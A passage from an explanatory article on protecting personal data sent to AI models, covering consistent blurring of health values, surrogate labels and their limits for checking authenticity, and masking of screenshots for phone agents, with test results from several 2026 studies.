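The team's system, RootGuard, blurs each original value once, stores the result and calculates everything else from it. In the example, it would send a weight of 84 and then a body mass index of 25.9. Multiplying 25.9 by 3.24 gives 84 again, so the service learns nothing new.

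The team tested this by simulating an attacker who knew how the blurring worked and what values were typical in the population. With separate blurring, the attacker's average error fell from 10.2 per cent after one query to 3.2 per cent after 16. With RootGuard, it stayed at 11.9 per cent regardless of the number of queries.

The team also used eight medical formulas and data from a US health survey to measure how useful the blurred values remained. At one setting, RootGuard's results were off by 7.8 per cent on average, compared with 20.3 per cent for separate blurring. This comparison slightly favours RootGuard, because it can use the full privacy allowance on a single release, while separate blurring divides it among several. RootGuard therefore adds less noise to each value than it did in the attack test.

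Blurring can still change a diagnosis. For HOMA, a measure of insulin resistance that multiplies glucose by insulin, RootGuard had a risk-class error of 19 per cent at the same setting. HOMA has three risk classes, and placing a patient one class off counts as half an error, so between 19 and 38 per cent of patients ended up in the wrong class. That error rate might be acceptable for a general article about diet, but not for deciding on treatment.

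### Meaning and authenticity

When a task depends on what a value means, some model or person has to read the value or something close to it. A model can't check whether a new medicine is safe to take with insulin if a surrogate replaces "insulin", unless the surrogate carries so much information about the drug that it amounts to another name for it. But the model doesn't need Ines's name, so the pharmacy can send her age and list of medicines with a label in place of her name, then restore the name in the answer. The provider still learns that somebody takes this combination of medicines, which may identify her if the combination is rare.

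Judging authenticity requires even more information. Suppose the pharmacy receives a request from `office@harrowbay-cl1nic.example`, with the digit 1 in place of the letter i, to change Ines's delivery address. A person or a model might spot the imitation, but not if the label [EMAIL_4] replaces the address, which is the only clue.

The runtime could compare the real address with the clinic's address on file and report that they differ. This comparison is safer than a judgement and needs no model. But an honest clinic that has changed its address would also fail, and somebody would then have to look at the email. Neither Deußer's team nor Liu's tested tasks like this, so the last row of the ordering is supported only by argument.

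### Screenshots and scans

Some agents operate a phone by looking at screenshots and deciding where to tap. To send Bob a beach photo, such an agent may pass through a list of recent chats and a gallery of family pictures. The provider's model receives every screen, including the faces in the pictures, which stay visible even if names in the text are replaced.

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAPED*, describe a program that masks parts of each screenshot before it leaves the phone. For Bob's photo, it would work roughly like this:

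1. A small local model reads the request and lists what the agent needs, here the contact Bob and a picture of a beach. A label replaces Bob's name in the version that goes to the provider.
2. On each screen, the program identifies the app and chooses a default. It shows everything in the settings, for example, but masks pictures in a gallery.
3. It finds the separate pieces of text, icons and images, and uncovers those that match the list. Another local model checks whether a photo really shows a beach.
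4. The provider's model receives the masked screenshot and chooses where to tap.

The team planted private details in 28 tasks and measured how much an observer could infer about them from the successful runs, giving some details more weight than others. The score was 0.766 with ordinary screenshots, 0.752 when the software replaced only text, and 0.268 with CAPED. Replacing only text, which protects most of Mr Teague's letters, made almost no difference here.

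The masking also made the agent less capable. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of ordinary phone tasks, it completed 64 of 116 tasks with CAPED and 77 without. CAPED also shows everything in an app it doesn't recognise, which is a risky default. The beach photo still goes to the provider because the agent has to see it to choose it.

*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) reports the same difficulty with another phone agent on AndroidWorld, where masking private information lowered success at every level of sensitivity. The agent did better when the information the task required was left visible, but still worse than with full screenshots, largely because the detector missed some private items and masked harmless ones. In *MaskClaw*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a program that can ask the user as well as show or mask information. It chooses based on the task, the recipient and the user's role,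 and learns from the user's corrections. In their tests, simpler methods tended to ask too often, mask too much or send the raw screenshot.

A scanned document is easier in one respect, because it doesn't change from one step to the next. If the pharmacy only needs to copy the details from a scanned prescription, a local program can convert the image to text, replace the personal data and send the resulting text. Handwriting is a problem, because a detector that looks for "Marlow" may miss the name if the program misread it as "Harlow".

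To check whether someone has forged the doctor's signature or changed a 1 to a 7 in the dose, the pharmacy has to show the original marks to a model or a pharmacist. The evidence is the shape of the ink, which neither the text nor a surrogate signature preserves. The pharmacy can still cover Ines's name and address first.
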